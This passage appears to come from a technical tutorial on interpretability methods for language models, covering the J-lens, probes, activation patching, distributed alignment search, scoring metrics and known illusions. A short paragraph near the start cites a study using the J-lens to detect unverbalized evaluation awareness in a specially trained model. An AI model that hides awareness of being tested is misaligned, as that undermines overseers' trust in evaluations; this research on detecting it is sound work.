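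False positives are harder to count. Anthropic's researchers report that the top tokens in the middle layers are usually interpretable, but that they couldn't interpret the tokens at some positions and haven't measured how often this happens. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, expects many false positives, both from errors in the method and from people misreading the lists. He recommends using the lens mainly to generate hypotheses. His caution seems right to me for any ranked word list, because a reader who already knows the expected answer and sees ten words at each of several hundred positions will often find something that fits.

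The result also depends on which words one looks for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the J-lens to predict whether a specially trained model would print a particular marker. The score was the chance that a random case with the marker ranks above a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The median score over four sets of prompts rose from 0.531 with Anthropic's word list to 0.717 with an extended list, although one set stayed near 0.5.

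### Replications on other models

Nanda's review includes a replication that reproduced several of the paper's findings. Anthropic invited the review, shared a draft of the paper, and published the review in a collection of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. But Nanda and two junior researchers fitted their own lens on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They used 25 prompts of 128 tokens instead of 1,000, and left out the first four tokens of each prompt because their activations were unusually large.

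They also noticed that on ambiguous text, such as a line that could be prose or the start of a poem, the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean", often shortly before "song" or "poem". Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, so its lens can show an idea in one token that an English vocabulary would split across several. Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model worse at working out the context, but Nanda calls the result preliminary, and such a push can also make a model worse simply by damaging it.

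A small number of prompts seems to be enough to fit a J-lens. In Anthropic's own tests, a J-lens fitted on 10 prompts already beat the other two lenses at finding intermediates, and more data helped only modestly. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) fitted lenses for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that also processes images, and found that the directions from 100 prompts were arranged across layers much like those from 1,000. The choice of token pairs to average over may matter more. When Yan and colleagues kept only the 20% of pairs with the largest Jacobians, the known intermediates appeared in the top ten at about 18% more places on average. This did not help with two-hop questions, and the team describes the work as unfinished.

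The J-lens did worse than the logit lens in an informal test on GPT-2 by a self-described beginner. It ranked the model's own next token lower at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium version. Fitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made no real difference.

Much of this is expected, because the test measured next-token prediction. Anthropic's researchers report that the J-lens is also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token in Sonnet 4.5, and they don't consider that a defect. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence improved the J-lens's average rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but it still lost.

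The J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead. This is harder to explain away, because averaging over later tokens should help it there. On GPT-2 small, it gave the actual tokens probabilities thousands of times lower than the logit lens did. The test did not look for known intermediate steps, so we still don't know whether the J-lens can find them in GPT-2. Anyone using it on a small or old model should first check it on problems where the intermediate step is known.

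### Which readout to try first

If the intermediate is known and is a single token, the J-lens is a good place to start. The *jacobian lens* collection on Hugging Face has ready-made lenses for a number of open models. For other models, the logit lens needs no fitting and often finds the same words in later layers. We can follow the score of "spider" across all layers and tokens, and compare it with the score of "ant" on the same prompt and on a matching prompt about ants. Unlike a probe, a lens fitted on general text isn't trained on the labelled problems, so it can't have learned to solve them from traces of the input.

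A probe is the next thing to try if the lens shows nothing, or if the intermediate is a long name or a number that the model splits into digits. The probe should be trained on varied wordings and tested on wordings and values left out of training.

A probe can't help with an unknown intermediate until the researcher has a candidate to test. To find candidates, the researcher should read the J-lens's top ten words in the middle layers, especially at punctuation and at the last token of the prompt, and write down candidates before looking at the model's answer. If the lists are fragments or make no sense, it is worth trying a sparse autoencoder, if one already exists for the model, or a method that describes activations in free text. The researcher can then test any candidate by writing new prompts that change the supposed intermediate and predicting how the readout should change.

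## Swapping the step and scoring the result

The ideal swap would change the intermediate sum in "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" from 21 to 25 and leave everything else in the activation alone. Nobody knows beforehand which directions encode the 21, so researchers usually start by replacing whole activations. They learn from this which layers and tokens matter, then search for the directions only there.

### Finding the layers and tokens

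To patch whole activations, the experimenter runs the model on the donor prompt and stores the residual stream at every layer and token. They then run the base prompt many times, each time replacing the vector at one layer and token with the stored vector from the same place, and record the answer. A short prompt requires several hundred runs, which use little compute when the answer is a token or two long.

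The two prompts have to match token by token. In a model that splits numbers into digits, the earlier donor (12 + 13) * 3 + 1 is one token longer than the base, so (7 + 18) * 3 + 1 is a better choice, since its bracket still equals 25 and its answer is still 76. Where the lengths can't match, the experimenter can pair tokens by their role. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does this for multiple-choice questions by always using the letter of the correct option, wherever it appears.

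In the lowest layers, overwriting the vector at "4" in effect changes the problem to (7 + 17) * 2 + 7, and the answer becomes 55. In the highest layers, only the last token affects the next word, and overwriting its vector gives the donor's answer, 76, so evidence about the sum has to come from the layers in between.

The closing bracket is a good place to patch because the donor's vector there can't contain the 3 or the final 1, which come later in the prompt. If overwriting the vector there gives 57, the patch must have transferred something about the contents of the bracket. The result doesn't show whether that was the sum, since it could also have been the 7 and the 18 separately. At the "=" sign, patching the whole vector may also transfer the donor's multiplier and finished answer.

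If overwriting one token doesn't change the answer, that token may still matter. The model may store the sum at two tokens, or it may read the 4 and the 17 directly at later tokens. Overwriting several neighbouring tokens at once, or one token across several layers, often shows whether the token matters.

Some researchers want to know which connections between individual attention heads and layers matter, and a large model has far too many of those to test one by one. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from slopes:

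*estimated effect ≈ (h_d − h_b) · (slope of the score at h_b)*

Here h_b and h_d are the base and donor activations, and the score is usually the difference between the model's scores for two answers. The estimate can be poor when the score doesn't change linearly between the two activations. In Mueller and colleagues' comparison, a version that takes slopes at several points between them did best on average. Exact patching of every connection did not always do best, perhaps because it measures each connection alone, and perhaps because they could only run it on fewer examples.

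### Choosing the directions

Once the layer and token are known, the simplest way to isolate the step is the subtraction of averages that gave the China direction earlier, here between prompts whose bracket comes to 25 and prompts whose bracket comes to 21:

*h' = h_b + (mean activation for 25 − mean activation for 21)*

This *difference of means* needs no training, so it has little room to overfit. But it includes everything that differs on average between the two groups, whether or not the model uses it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows how much of such a vector can be irrelevant. For each of 90 two-hop prompts, the researchers split the vector for the unspoken entity into its J-space component and the rest. The J-space component typically explained only 10–15% of the vector's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer to the predicted one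 on 61% of prompts, compared with 28% when they swapped the rest.

J-lens directions need no examples of the problem, but they exist only for single-token steps. In three Claude models, Anthropic's researchers changed the answer substantially more often by swapping along J-lens directions than along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) instead learns the directions from the effect that a swap should have. It can find a quantity that has no name in the model's vocabulary and is spread over many neurons. It needs a causal graph, a large set of prompt pairs and access to the model's gradients. Because DAS optimises for the outcome the experimenter hopes to see, only results on prompt pairs not used in training count as evidence, and even these can mislead in ways the next section covers.

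### How DAS learns a subspace

DAS describes the subspace by a matrix R with one row for each entry of the residual stream and k columns. Each column is a direction of length one, at right angles to the others. Multiplying an activation by Rᵀ gives its k coordinates inside the subspace, and the intervention replaces the base's coordinates with the donor's:

*h' = h_b + R(Rᵀh_d − Rᵀh_b)*

For example, a stream might have three entries, with a subspace spanned by the single direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). A base activation of (2, 1, 5) has the coordinate 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and a donor activation of (9, 2, −3) has the coordinate 7. To give the base the donor's coordinate, we move it by 5 along the direction. This adds (3, 4, 0) and gives (5, 5, 5). The third entry stays at 5 because it lies outside the subspace.

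Training begins with random directions. For each pair of prompts, the experimenter uses the causal graph to work out what the model should answer after the swap, such as 57. The model then runs with h' in place of h_b, and a loss measures how little probability it gives to 57. Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce this loss, using gradients passed back through the upper layers. Because the model's weights stay frozen, training cannot teach the model to add and can only find a subspace that the model already responds to in this way.

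If k, the number of directions, equals the size of the stream, the formula reduces to h' = h_d and the swap is a whole-activation patch, with all its faults. If k is too small, the swap misses part of the variable. Researchers commonly try several values and keep the smallest that does nearly as well as the best. Juan and colleagues got their best score with 32 directions and settled on 22, the smallest k they tried that kept at least 90% of that score in all four of their conditions. They were looking for the number the model was about to print rather than an intermediate step.

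### Two true-or-false steps in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues were the first to apply the method to a model with billions of weights. They studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-weight model trained to follow instructions. Alpaca had to say yes if a price lay between two given amounts and no otherwise, and it answered correctly 85% of the time.

They wrote down four causal graphs that would each solve the task perfectly. One checks whether the price is above the lower bound and stores the result as true or false. Another stores two such results, one for each bound. A third checks whether the price is close enough to the midpoint of the bracket. The last stores the bracket as a single interval and compares the price with it.

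Even with only two possible answers, the graph with two checks allows a donor whose answer differs from the predicted one. Suppose the base input has a price of $9.50 and a bracket from $1.30 to $8.55. The price is above the lower bound but not below the upper one, so the answer is no. The donor input has a price of $2.00 and a bracket from $4.00 to $9.00. This price is below the upper bound but not above the lower one, so the answer is also no. If the experimenter transfers only "below the upper bound: true" into the base run, both conditions hold there and the model should output yes, an answer that neither run gives by itself.

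At the best layer and token, the graph with one check reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.90 and the graph with two checks reached 0.86. The midpoint graph reached 0.70 and the interval graph 0.72. The two highest results are compatible, since a model that checks both bounds also checks the lower one. The checks were clearest around layer 10, a token or two after the price. They were weaker over the next few tokens and reappeared at the end of the prompt, which suggests that the model copies them there before answering.

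Wu and colleagues also tested whether the directions were specific to the training prompts. They learned a subspace with the bracket fixed at $5.49 to $8.49 and used it unchanged on a bracket from $2.51 to $5.51. Accuracy was 0.94 on the old bracket and 0.95 on the new one. Directions learned with "yes" and "no" as the answers still scored 0.83 when the instruction asked for "True" and "False", although they worked less well in the top layers at the last token, where the model is already computing its output word. On problems that Alpaca had got wrong, the score was still 0.71, so Alpaca may have run the same checks on those problems and only narrowly missed the right answer.

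Their version, *Boundless DAS*, also learns the size of the subspace. It rotates the whole activation and gives every rotated coordinate a weight between 0 (keep the base's value) and 1 (take the donor's). Training moves the boundary between kept and swapped coordinates and gradually sharpens it until every weight is 0 or 1. Each check ended up with 5–10% of Alpaca's 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400. A true-or-false value could fit on a single direction, so these subspaces probably contain much besides the checks.

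### Exchanging two J-lens coordinates

A J-lens swap needs no donor run. The experimenter takes the J-lens vector v_s of the word the model seems to be using ("spider") and the vector v_t of its replacement ("ant"), and places them side by side in a matrix V = [v_s v_t]. The next step is to find how much of each the activation contains:

*c = V⁺h*

V⁺ is the *pseudoinverse* of V. It gives the two amounts whose weighted sum of v_s and v_t comes closest to h. The experimenter exchanges the two entries of c, which we can write as σ(c), and puts the result back:

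*h' = h + V(σ(c) − c)*

With v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 0.4, 5), the amounts a and b must satisfy a + 0.6b = 2 and 0.8b = 0.4. So b = 0.5 and a = 1.7, which gives c = (1.7, 0.5). Swapping the two amounts changes c to (0.5, 1.7). The first entry of the new vector is then 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.7 = 1.52, and the second is 0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36. The third stays at 5 because both words' vectors are 0 in that entry, so the patched vector is (1.52, 1.36, 5).

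Plain inner products would have given 2 for "spider" and 1.52 for "ant" instead of 1.7 and 0.5. They count the overlap between the two vectors twice, so the activation would seem to contain about three-quarters as much "ant" as "spider". Related words often have similar vectors, so the correction matters in practice.

The experimenter has to repeat the exchange across a band of layers, and usually at every token, because later layers might otherwise recompute "spider" from the prompt. The coordinates should come from the unaltered run, since exchanging the same pair twice would restore "spider". When Anthropic's researchers did this on the prompt about the animal that spins webs, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-hop prompts, each with a randomly chosen replacement of the same kind, the answer matching the replacement ranked first in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and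 in 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Without a donor run, the swap cannot carry over a donor's answer, but the "ant" vector might contain a little of "6". To check, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate with direct swaps of the answer, "8" for "6", in different ranges of layers. If the intermediate swap worked only through a trace of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

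The formula also explains one way these swaps fail. The change is proportional to the difference between the two coordinates, so if the activation contained little "spider", exchanging it for "ant" hardly changes anything. In a larger test, the researchers replaced a country, month, animal or number word with another of its kind while the model answered questions about it, such as a country's capital or language. The swaps failed mostly where the original word's direction was weak before the intervention. Country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 cases and number swaps in none of 48.

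Doubling the change raised the total from 76 to 101 of 192. In the small example, this would turn c into (−0.7, 2.9), with a negative "spider" component and an "ant" component larger than either had been before. The model may never produce a vector like this by itself. Using a donor run reduces this risk because every value it supplies has occurred in a real run, even if the combination with the base's other values has not.

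### Swapping, adding, removing and holding still

Besides swapping, an experimenter can add a direction, remove one (ablation), or hold coordinates at their old values while something else changes (clamping). The example vector shows how the operations differ.

| Operation | h = (2, 0.4, 5) becomes | What a changed answer bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Swap "spider" and "ant" | (1.52, 1.36, 5) | Whether changing this step is enough to redirect the answer |
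| Add 1.2 × "ant" | (2.72, 1.36, 5) | Whether the direction is enough to produce an effect |
| Ablate "spider" | (0, 0.4, 5) | Whether the answer needs this direction |
| Clamp both words after a change elsewhere has given (1.52, 1.36, 9) | (2, 0.4, 9) | Whether the change acts through these two coordinates |

A successful swap is evidence that changing this part, with everything else in the run left as it was, is sufficient to redirect the answer to the predicted one. It does not show that the model has no other way of reaching an answer. If a second copy of "spider" exists elsewhere, the swap outweighed it without removing it.

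Adding a direction also tests sufficiency, but less strictly. The old value stays in place, and the experimenter chooses the strength, which matters because almost any direction will change the output if it is large enough. The evidence is stronger when the effect is specific. Anthropic's researchers told a model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, then added the J-lens vector for "lightning" while the model processed the prompt. The model named lightning at the point in its reply where it reported the thought, and not before. This shows that the direction can supply the content of a report, but not that it does so in an ordinary run.

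Ablation tests whether the model needs a direction to produce its answer. For a direction v of length one, the experimenter subtracts (v · h)v from the activation h, which leaves no component along v. If the answer stays the same, the model either did not need the direction or had another way to reach the answer. If the answer becomes wrong, the direction mattered, but this result alone does not show what it encoded. The experiment also needs a control that changes the activation by the same amount, because any kind of damage can make the answer wrong.

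Whether a model needs an intermediate step also depends on the layer and the question. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the model read 63 sentences that hinted at something, such as France through croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. It had to name either the country the sentence described or a different one. Removing the "France" direction in late layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it in earlier layers barely affected naming the described country, but the model failed to avoid "France" about five times as often when asked for a different one. Removing the same amount of another country's direction had a clearly smaller effect.

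Clamping helps show how an effect reaches the answer. It corresponds to the direct effect in the mediation analysis of Vig and colleagues. Swapping the part of a difference-of-means vector that lies outside the J-space changed the answer on 28% of prompts, possibly because later layers turned the altered remainder back into J-space content. To test this, the researchers repeated the swap while clamping the original step's J-space coordinates to their values from the unaltered run. The rate fell to 6%, which suggests that most of the effect had gone through the J-space.

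I would put this a little more cautiously than the paper does. If the original step was China and the replacement France, the clamped coordinates keep supplying "China" to every later layer, which pulls the answer back towards the original. The remainder might have some direct influence that is too weak to overcome this.

### Three scores for one swap

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of all swaps that produce the answer the causal graph predicts. The *top-1 flip rate* is the share of swaps that make the replacement's answer the model's most likely next token, counting only pairs where that answer differs from the original one. IIA often includes pairs where the graph predicts no change, such as two prices that are both above their lower bounds. These pairs are useful because they lower the score of a swap that disrupts things it should leave alone, but a swap that does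 nothing counts as correct on them.

The *change in log-probability* registers movement that falls short of a flip:

*Δ = log p(predicted answer after the swap) − log p(predicted answer before it)*

Suppose a model gives "8" a probability of 90% and "6" a probability of 0.1%. After the swap, which the graph predicts should change the answer to "6", "8" is at 60% and "6" is at 30%. "6" has become 300 times as likely, an increase of 5.7 in natural log probability. The flip rate is zero because "8" is still the most likely answer. If the top answer never changes in any trial, and the graph predicts no change for half of the pairs, IIA is 50%, the same as it would be without the swap.

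In the test above, the flip rate for number words was zero. Across the whole test, the replacement's answer still appeared further down the model's ranking in many of the failed swaps. These ranks, and the additional successes at double strength, suggest that at least some of the failed swaps were too weak, although someone who saw only the flip rate would conclude that they had missed the relevant directions.

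Log-probability can also make a swap look more effective than it is. An answer whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand gains 4.6 in log-probability, but the model will still almost never give it. A swap that merely disrupts the model spreads probability over many answers, including the predicted one. Comparing the predicted answer's gain with that of a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "4" legs, helps to detect this.

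The score also depends on how much of the answer has to be right. In a model that prints digits one at a time, a swap that should give 57 gets credit for 51 if the experimenter checks only the next token. Juan and colleagues let the model finish the number and counted only complete matches.

These scores mean little without a baseline. In Alpaca, random directions gave an IIA of about 0.50 for the two successful graphs and about 0.60 for the other two, because the swap was often predicted to leave the answer unchanged. The interval graph's 0.72 is therefore much less impressive than it looks. At one of the best locations for the graph with two checks, replacing the learned directions with random ones lowered the score from 0.83 to 0.53. Wu and colleagues also ran the method on a network of the same design with random weights, which could not do the task. The method scored up to 0.69 on that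 network, about the same as always giving the most frequent answer (0.66), and the score dropped to zero when they tried the same directions under changed conditions.

### Comparing the methods on common tasks

Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of locating a variable, using the same prompts, models and scores for each. They swapped the whole activation vector, individual neurons (its entries), principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), features of sparse autoencoders, and subspaces learned with DAS. For neurons, components and features, they trained a mask to select which ones to swap. All methods except the whole-vector swap were trained using the causal graph, but only DAS also used it to learn the directions.

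In one task, the model reads that a box is brown and then picks the letter of the right colour from four options. The hypothesised step is the position of the right option in the list. In some donor prompts, the right option is in a different position and the options have different letters from those in the base prompt. Swapping the position should make the model give the letter at that new position in the base prompt's list, whereas swapping the finished answer would make it give the donor's letter. In another task, swapping a city's continent must change the answer to a question about the continent but not the answers to questions about the city's language or country. In a third task, the hypothesised step is the carried 1 in sums such as 17 + 25. If it is replaced with the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

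The scores below are interchange intervention accuracies, in percent, for Llama-3.1 8B. Each cell gives the average over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| What the swap replaces | Position of the right option | Continent of a city | Carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
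| Selected autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

DAS performed best overall, as expected of the method with the most supervision, and Mueller and colleagues treat it as a ceiling for comparing the other methods. More surprisingly, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons, and often did worse, although sparse autoencoders are meant to separate concepts that neurons mix together. The benchmark used publicly available autoencoders trained on general text, so autoencoders trained for these tasks might do better. Still, a researcher who already knows which variable to look for has little reason to start with a sparse autoencoder.

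A whole-vector swap has to be followed by a narrower one. When the target was the answer letter, the whole-vector swap scored 100% at the best layer in Llama, as good as DAS. When the target was the option's position, it scored only 68%. The activation that contains the position also contains the answer, or soon will, and only a narrower swap can separate them.

No method isolated the carry well. The best result in Llama was 65%, and Mueller and colleagues describe the results for Gemma-2, which processes numbers digit by digit, as no better than chance. These models may add without carrying, or they may encode the carry in a non-linear form that no set of directions can isolate.

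A competition held on the benchmark later in 2025 provides some evidence that straight directions are too restrictive. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entries using non-linear functions or small neural networks to transform the activations located variables substantially better than the earlier methods. But a more flexible transformation can also more easily produce the predicted answers without finding anything the model itself uses.

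## When a probe or a swap misleads

A probe can recover a step that the model does not use. A swap can produce the predicted answer through a mechanism that the model never uses in an ordinary run, or leave the answer unchanged even though the model relies on the step.

### A quantity that is present but not passed on

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Ishita Darade and Sushrut Thorat trained small transformers to convert numbers to other bases. The prompt gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from the right and starting at 0. In base 16, for example, 255 has the digits 15 and 15, so the answer is 15 for both D = 0 and D = 1, and 00 for D = 2. A formula gives the answer in steps:

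*answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B*

The half-brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. Three ten-layer models, trained from different random weights, averaged 99.83% on combinations of number and base that were not in their training data.

Probe results suggested that the models follow the formula. At the token for D, which comes after N and B in the prompt, a linear probe predicted B^D with an R² (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) of 1.00, and both N / B^D and its rounded value with an R² of 0.96. The answer was easiest to read late in the network, at the positions that produce the output. A linear regression on N, B and D gave an R² of only 0.25 for B^D and 0.50 for the quotients, so simple correlations with the inputs explain only part of the probes' success.

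But probes also did well on networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as after training. An untrained network can't do the task, but it still mixes its inputs in many non-linear ways. These models have a width of 384, so a probe can weight 384 such mixtures, which is probably enough to approximate many functions of three small numbers.

Darade and Thorat tested what the output positions receive from D's token by replacing only the keys and values those positions read from it, in every layer, with ones from a donor run. For example, the base prompt might ask for digit 1 of 255 in base 16, which is 15, and the donor prompt for the same digit of 100, which is 6. If D's token passed on the quotient, the model should then answer 6. The models gave their original answer every time when the donor differed only in N or only in B, but gave the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases when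 it differed only in D.

The output positions therefore read D from this token and do not use the quotient that a probe finds there. The depth at which they read D is consistent with this. When the researchers blocked attention from the output positions to D's token in layers 2 to 9, accuracy was still 91%, but it fell to 35% when they also blocked layer 1. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 1 reads what the token held after a single layer, where D itself is certainly available.

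This conclusion applies only to the route from D's token to the output. The models may still compute the quotient at the output positions, where N, B and D arrive mostly by separate routes. Darade and Thorat did not work out what happens there, but they searched for a small set of attention connections that could do the task alone. About 20% of the connections were enough for 93.4% accuracy, and they found no consistent sign that the models combine the three inputs before the output positions.

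They suggest that the unused quotient may be a by-product. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at the output may also run at other positions, where it doesn't affect the answer. Something similar may explain the country that Merin could decode at the last token of a prompt but could not use to change the answer.

### A swap that works through an unused path

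*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a swap restricted to a few directions can create the very effect it is supposed to detect. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the rest of the model uses only the second. The activation is (−1, 0) in the base run and (1, 0) in the donor run. The first coordinate distinguishes the two prompts, but swapping it alone has no effect because the rest of the model doesn't use it. Swapping the second alone also has no effect, because it is 0 in both runs.

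Now suppose we swap along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The base has the coordinate −1/√2 along v and the donor has 1/√2, so

*h' = (−1, 0) + (1/√2 + 1/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)*

The second coordinate is now 1, and the output changes. The information about which prompt is which came from a direction that doesn't affect the output, which Makelov and colleagues call *disconnected*. The effect came from a direction that never varies in ordinary runs, which they call *dormant*. Because DAS trains its directions to produce the predicted answer, training favors such a diagonal if one exists.

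Replacing the whole activation would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged. A narrow swap that changes the output more than a full swap at the same place is therefore a warning sign.

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The intermediate step is whether the repeated name came first or second. According to earlier work by Wang and colleagues, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information to the last token, and heads in layers 9 to 11 read it. The *MLP* of layer 8, the part of the layer that processes each position separately, contributes little. An MLP is also a likely place for disconnected directions. This one computes 3,072 hidden values and compresses them into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden values have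 no effect on anything that follows.

They used DAS to find a single direction among these hidden values, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then measured the percentage by which each swap reduced the right name's lead in score over the other name. At 100%, the lead is zero on average, and above that the model tends to score the other name higher.

| What the swap replaces | Reduction of the right name's lead | Share of answers changed |
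|---|---|---|
| All hidden values of the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The learned direction in the MLP had a sizable effect, although replacing all the hidden values had almost none. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of its effect. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same removal.

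### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute that this is an illusion. The swap in the MLP changed only 4.2% of the answers, while GPT-2 gets over 90% of these sentences right, so they would have concluded that DAS had found nothing there. They also object to the measure. If the model gives one name 50.5% and the other 49.5%, lowering the first to 50.25% removes half the lead without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure, arguing that several components often contribute to the same signal. Three components that each reliably remove half the lead would together change the answer, though none of them could alone.

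The reply's criticism of a second experiment, on recalled facts, seems stronger. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model output the donor's answer, so its success isn't evidence of an intermediate step. The direction probably wouldn't work on any other fact either. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on separate ones.

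Their main theoretical objection is that a genuine direction can also have a disconnected part, because activations naturally vary in ways that the next layer ignores. They illustrate this with a toy network from the original paper, whose hidden units hold (x, 0, x) and whose output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The third unit carries the signal, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When x is 1 in the base and 5 in the donor, swapping along the full direction gives an output of 5, but by their calculation swapping along the remainder gives only 1.8. The test would therefore classify the genuine direction as an illusion.

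However, the 1.8 depends on leaving the remainder at its length of 0.45. DAS uses directions of length one, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of 5 again. The rescaled test also gives 5 for the illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, so it doesn't support Makelov and colleagues either. Every remainder points the same way because this network's output depends on only one direction, so the toy network can't show whether the test is a good one. Makelov and colleagues also note that the labels are artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the directions.

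The experimental results are less contested. Wu and colleagues repeated the search on GPT-2 and got nearly the same scores, 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues agree that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to the problem. Researchers are fairly well protected against this error if they make swaps in the residual stream, test on new examples and require the swap to change the answer.

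### When the method does the computing

DAS uses a rotation to pick out the coordinates it swaps. A more general version can use any reversible function, called an *alignment map*, which would help if a model stores the sum 21 along a curve instead of a straight line. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without limits on this function, practically any network matches any algorithm that solves the same task.

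The proof assumes that every input leaves a distinct activation in every layer, that some activation in each layer can produce each possible output, and that the network solves the task. It also needs a countable set of inputs and enough neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order. The earlier problem, (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, shows why this is enough. Because each prompt has its own activation, an unrestricted map can identify the prompt and rewrite the activation as two pieces of information, "the bracket is 21" and "times 2, plus 7". The experimenter replaces the first piece with "the bracket is 25". The map then computes the new result, 57, and returns some activation from which the model prints 57. The swap succeeds perfectly even though the map did the arithmetic and the model may never have computed a sum.

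Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that maps can learn to do this, using sentences with two names, like the ones above, and small models from the Pythia family. The hypothesised step was identifying which of two orders the names appear in. With a flexible map, the swaps were almost perfectly accurate in models with random weights. Sutter and colleagues also matched the algorithm to trained models with 31 and 70 million weights, which can't do the task. The largest model, with 410 million weights, began to learn the task around training step 3,000. But when the map was an eight-layer neural network, the swaps were nearly perfectly accurate at every stage, including before training.

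Linear maps followed the model's actual ability much more closely and came near a perfect score only once the model was fully trained. This is the main benefit of allowing only linear maps. A rotation can't recognise individual prompts and look up answers, so the later layers have to do most of the computation. The restriction doesn't fully prevent misleading scores, since linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task. Sutter and colleagues also say they can't formally justify trusting linear results more.

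The restriction also has a drawback, because a linear method will miss a variable that the model stores non-linearly. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causally active variable this way, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. Sutter and colleagues cite a growing body of evidence for non-linear encoding.

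If a researcher has reason to try a flexible map, it helps to test it on new values. The flexible map's accuracy was low when the names in the test sentences did not occur in the training sentences. For the arithmetic problem, the researcher would train the map on some bracket values and test it on others. A second check is to apply the same method to an untrained copy of the model, where any success must come from the map. The non-linear entries in the 2025 BlackboxNLP competition located variables better than earlier methods, but they need both checks before anyone concludes that the models store those variables non-linearly.

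A follow-up by some of the same researchers shows that linear maps can go wrong too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, ask us to imagine testing an absurd hypothesis, that an English model uses the gender of a subject to choose between "is" and "are". Suppose one coordinate encodes gender (−1 for a man, 1 for a woman) and another controls the verb (−1 for singular, 1 for plural). "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −1). A general linear map can read the difference along one direction and write it along another. It can read the difference in gender, which is 2, and add it to both coordinates:

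*(−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1)*

The model now continues with "are", as the absurd hypothesis predicts. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so along the diagonal it would reach only (0, 0) in this example. It would get further if the gender coordinate varied more.

The model uses the verb direction here all the time, unlike the dormant direction in the earlier illusion, so checking that both directions are active in normal text will not reveal the problem. *Parasite Features* reports that DAS, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, finds such false variables in real models, both for grammatical agreement and for adding two-digit numbers.

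To check for the problem in the example, researchers can run the same search for a hypothesis they know is false, and distrust the method if the false hypothesis scores as well as the true one. They can also find the directions by another method, such as taking the average difference between sentences about women and sentences about men. If both groups have equally many plural subjects, this difference contains no verb component, so adding it would not change "is" to "are".

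### Activations that the model never produces

A swap combines parts of two runs and may create a state that no prompt would produce. The later layers then receive an input unlike any they received in training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this is common. It distinguished harmless departures, which have no effect on later layers, from pernicious ones, which produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model doesn't otherwise use.

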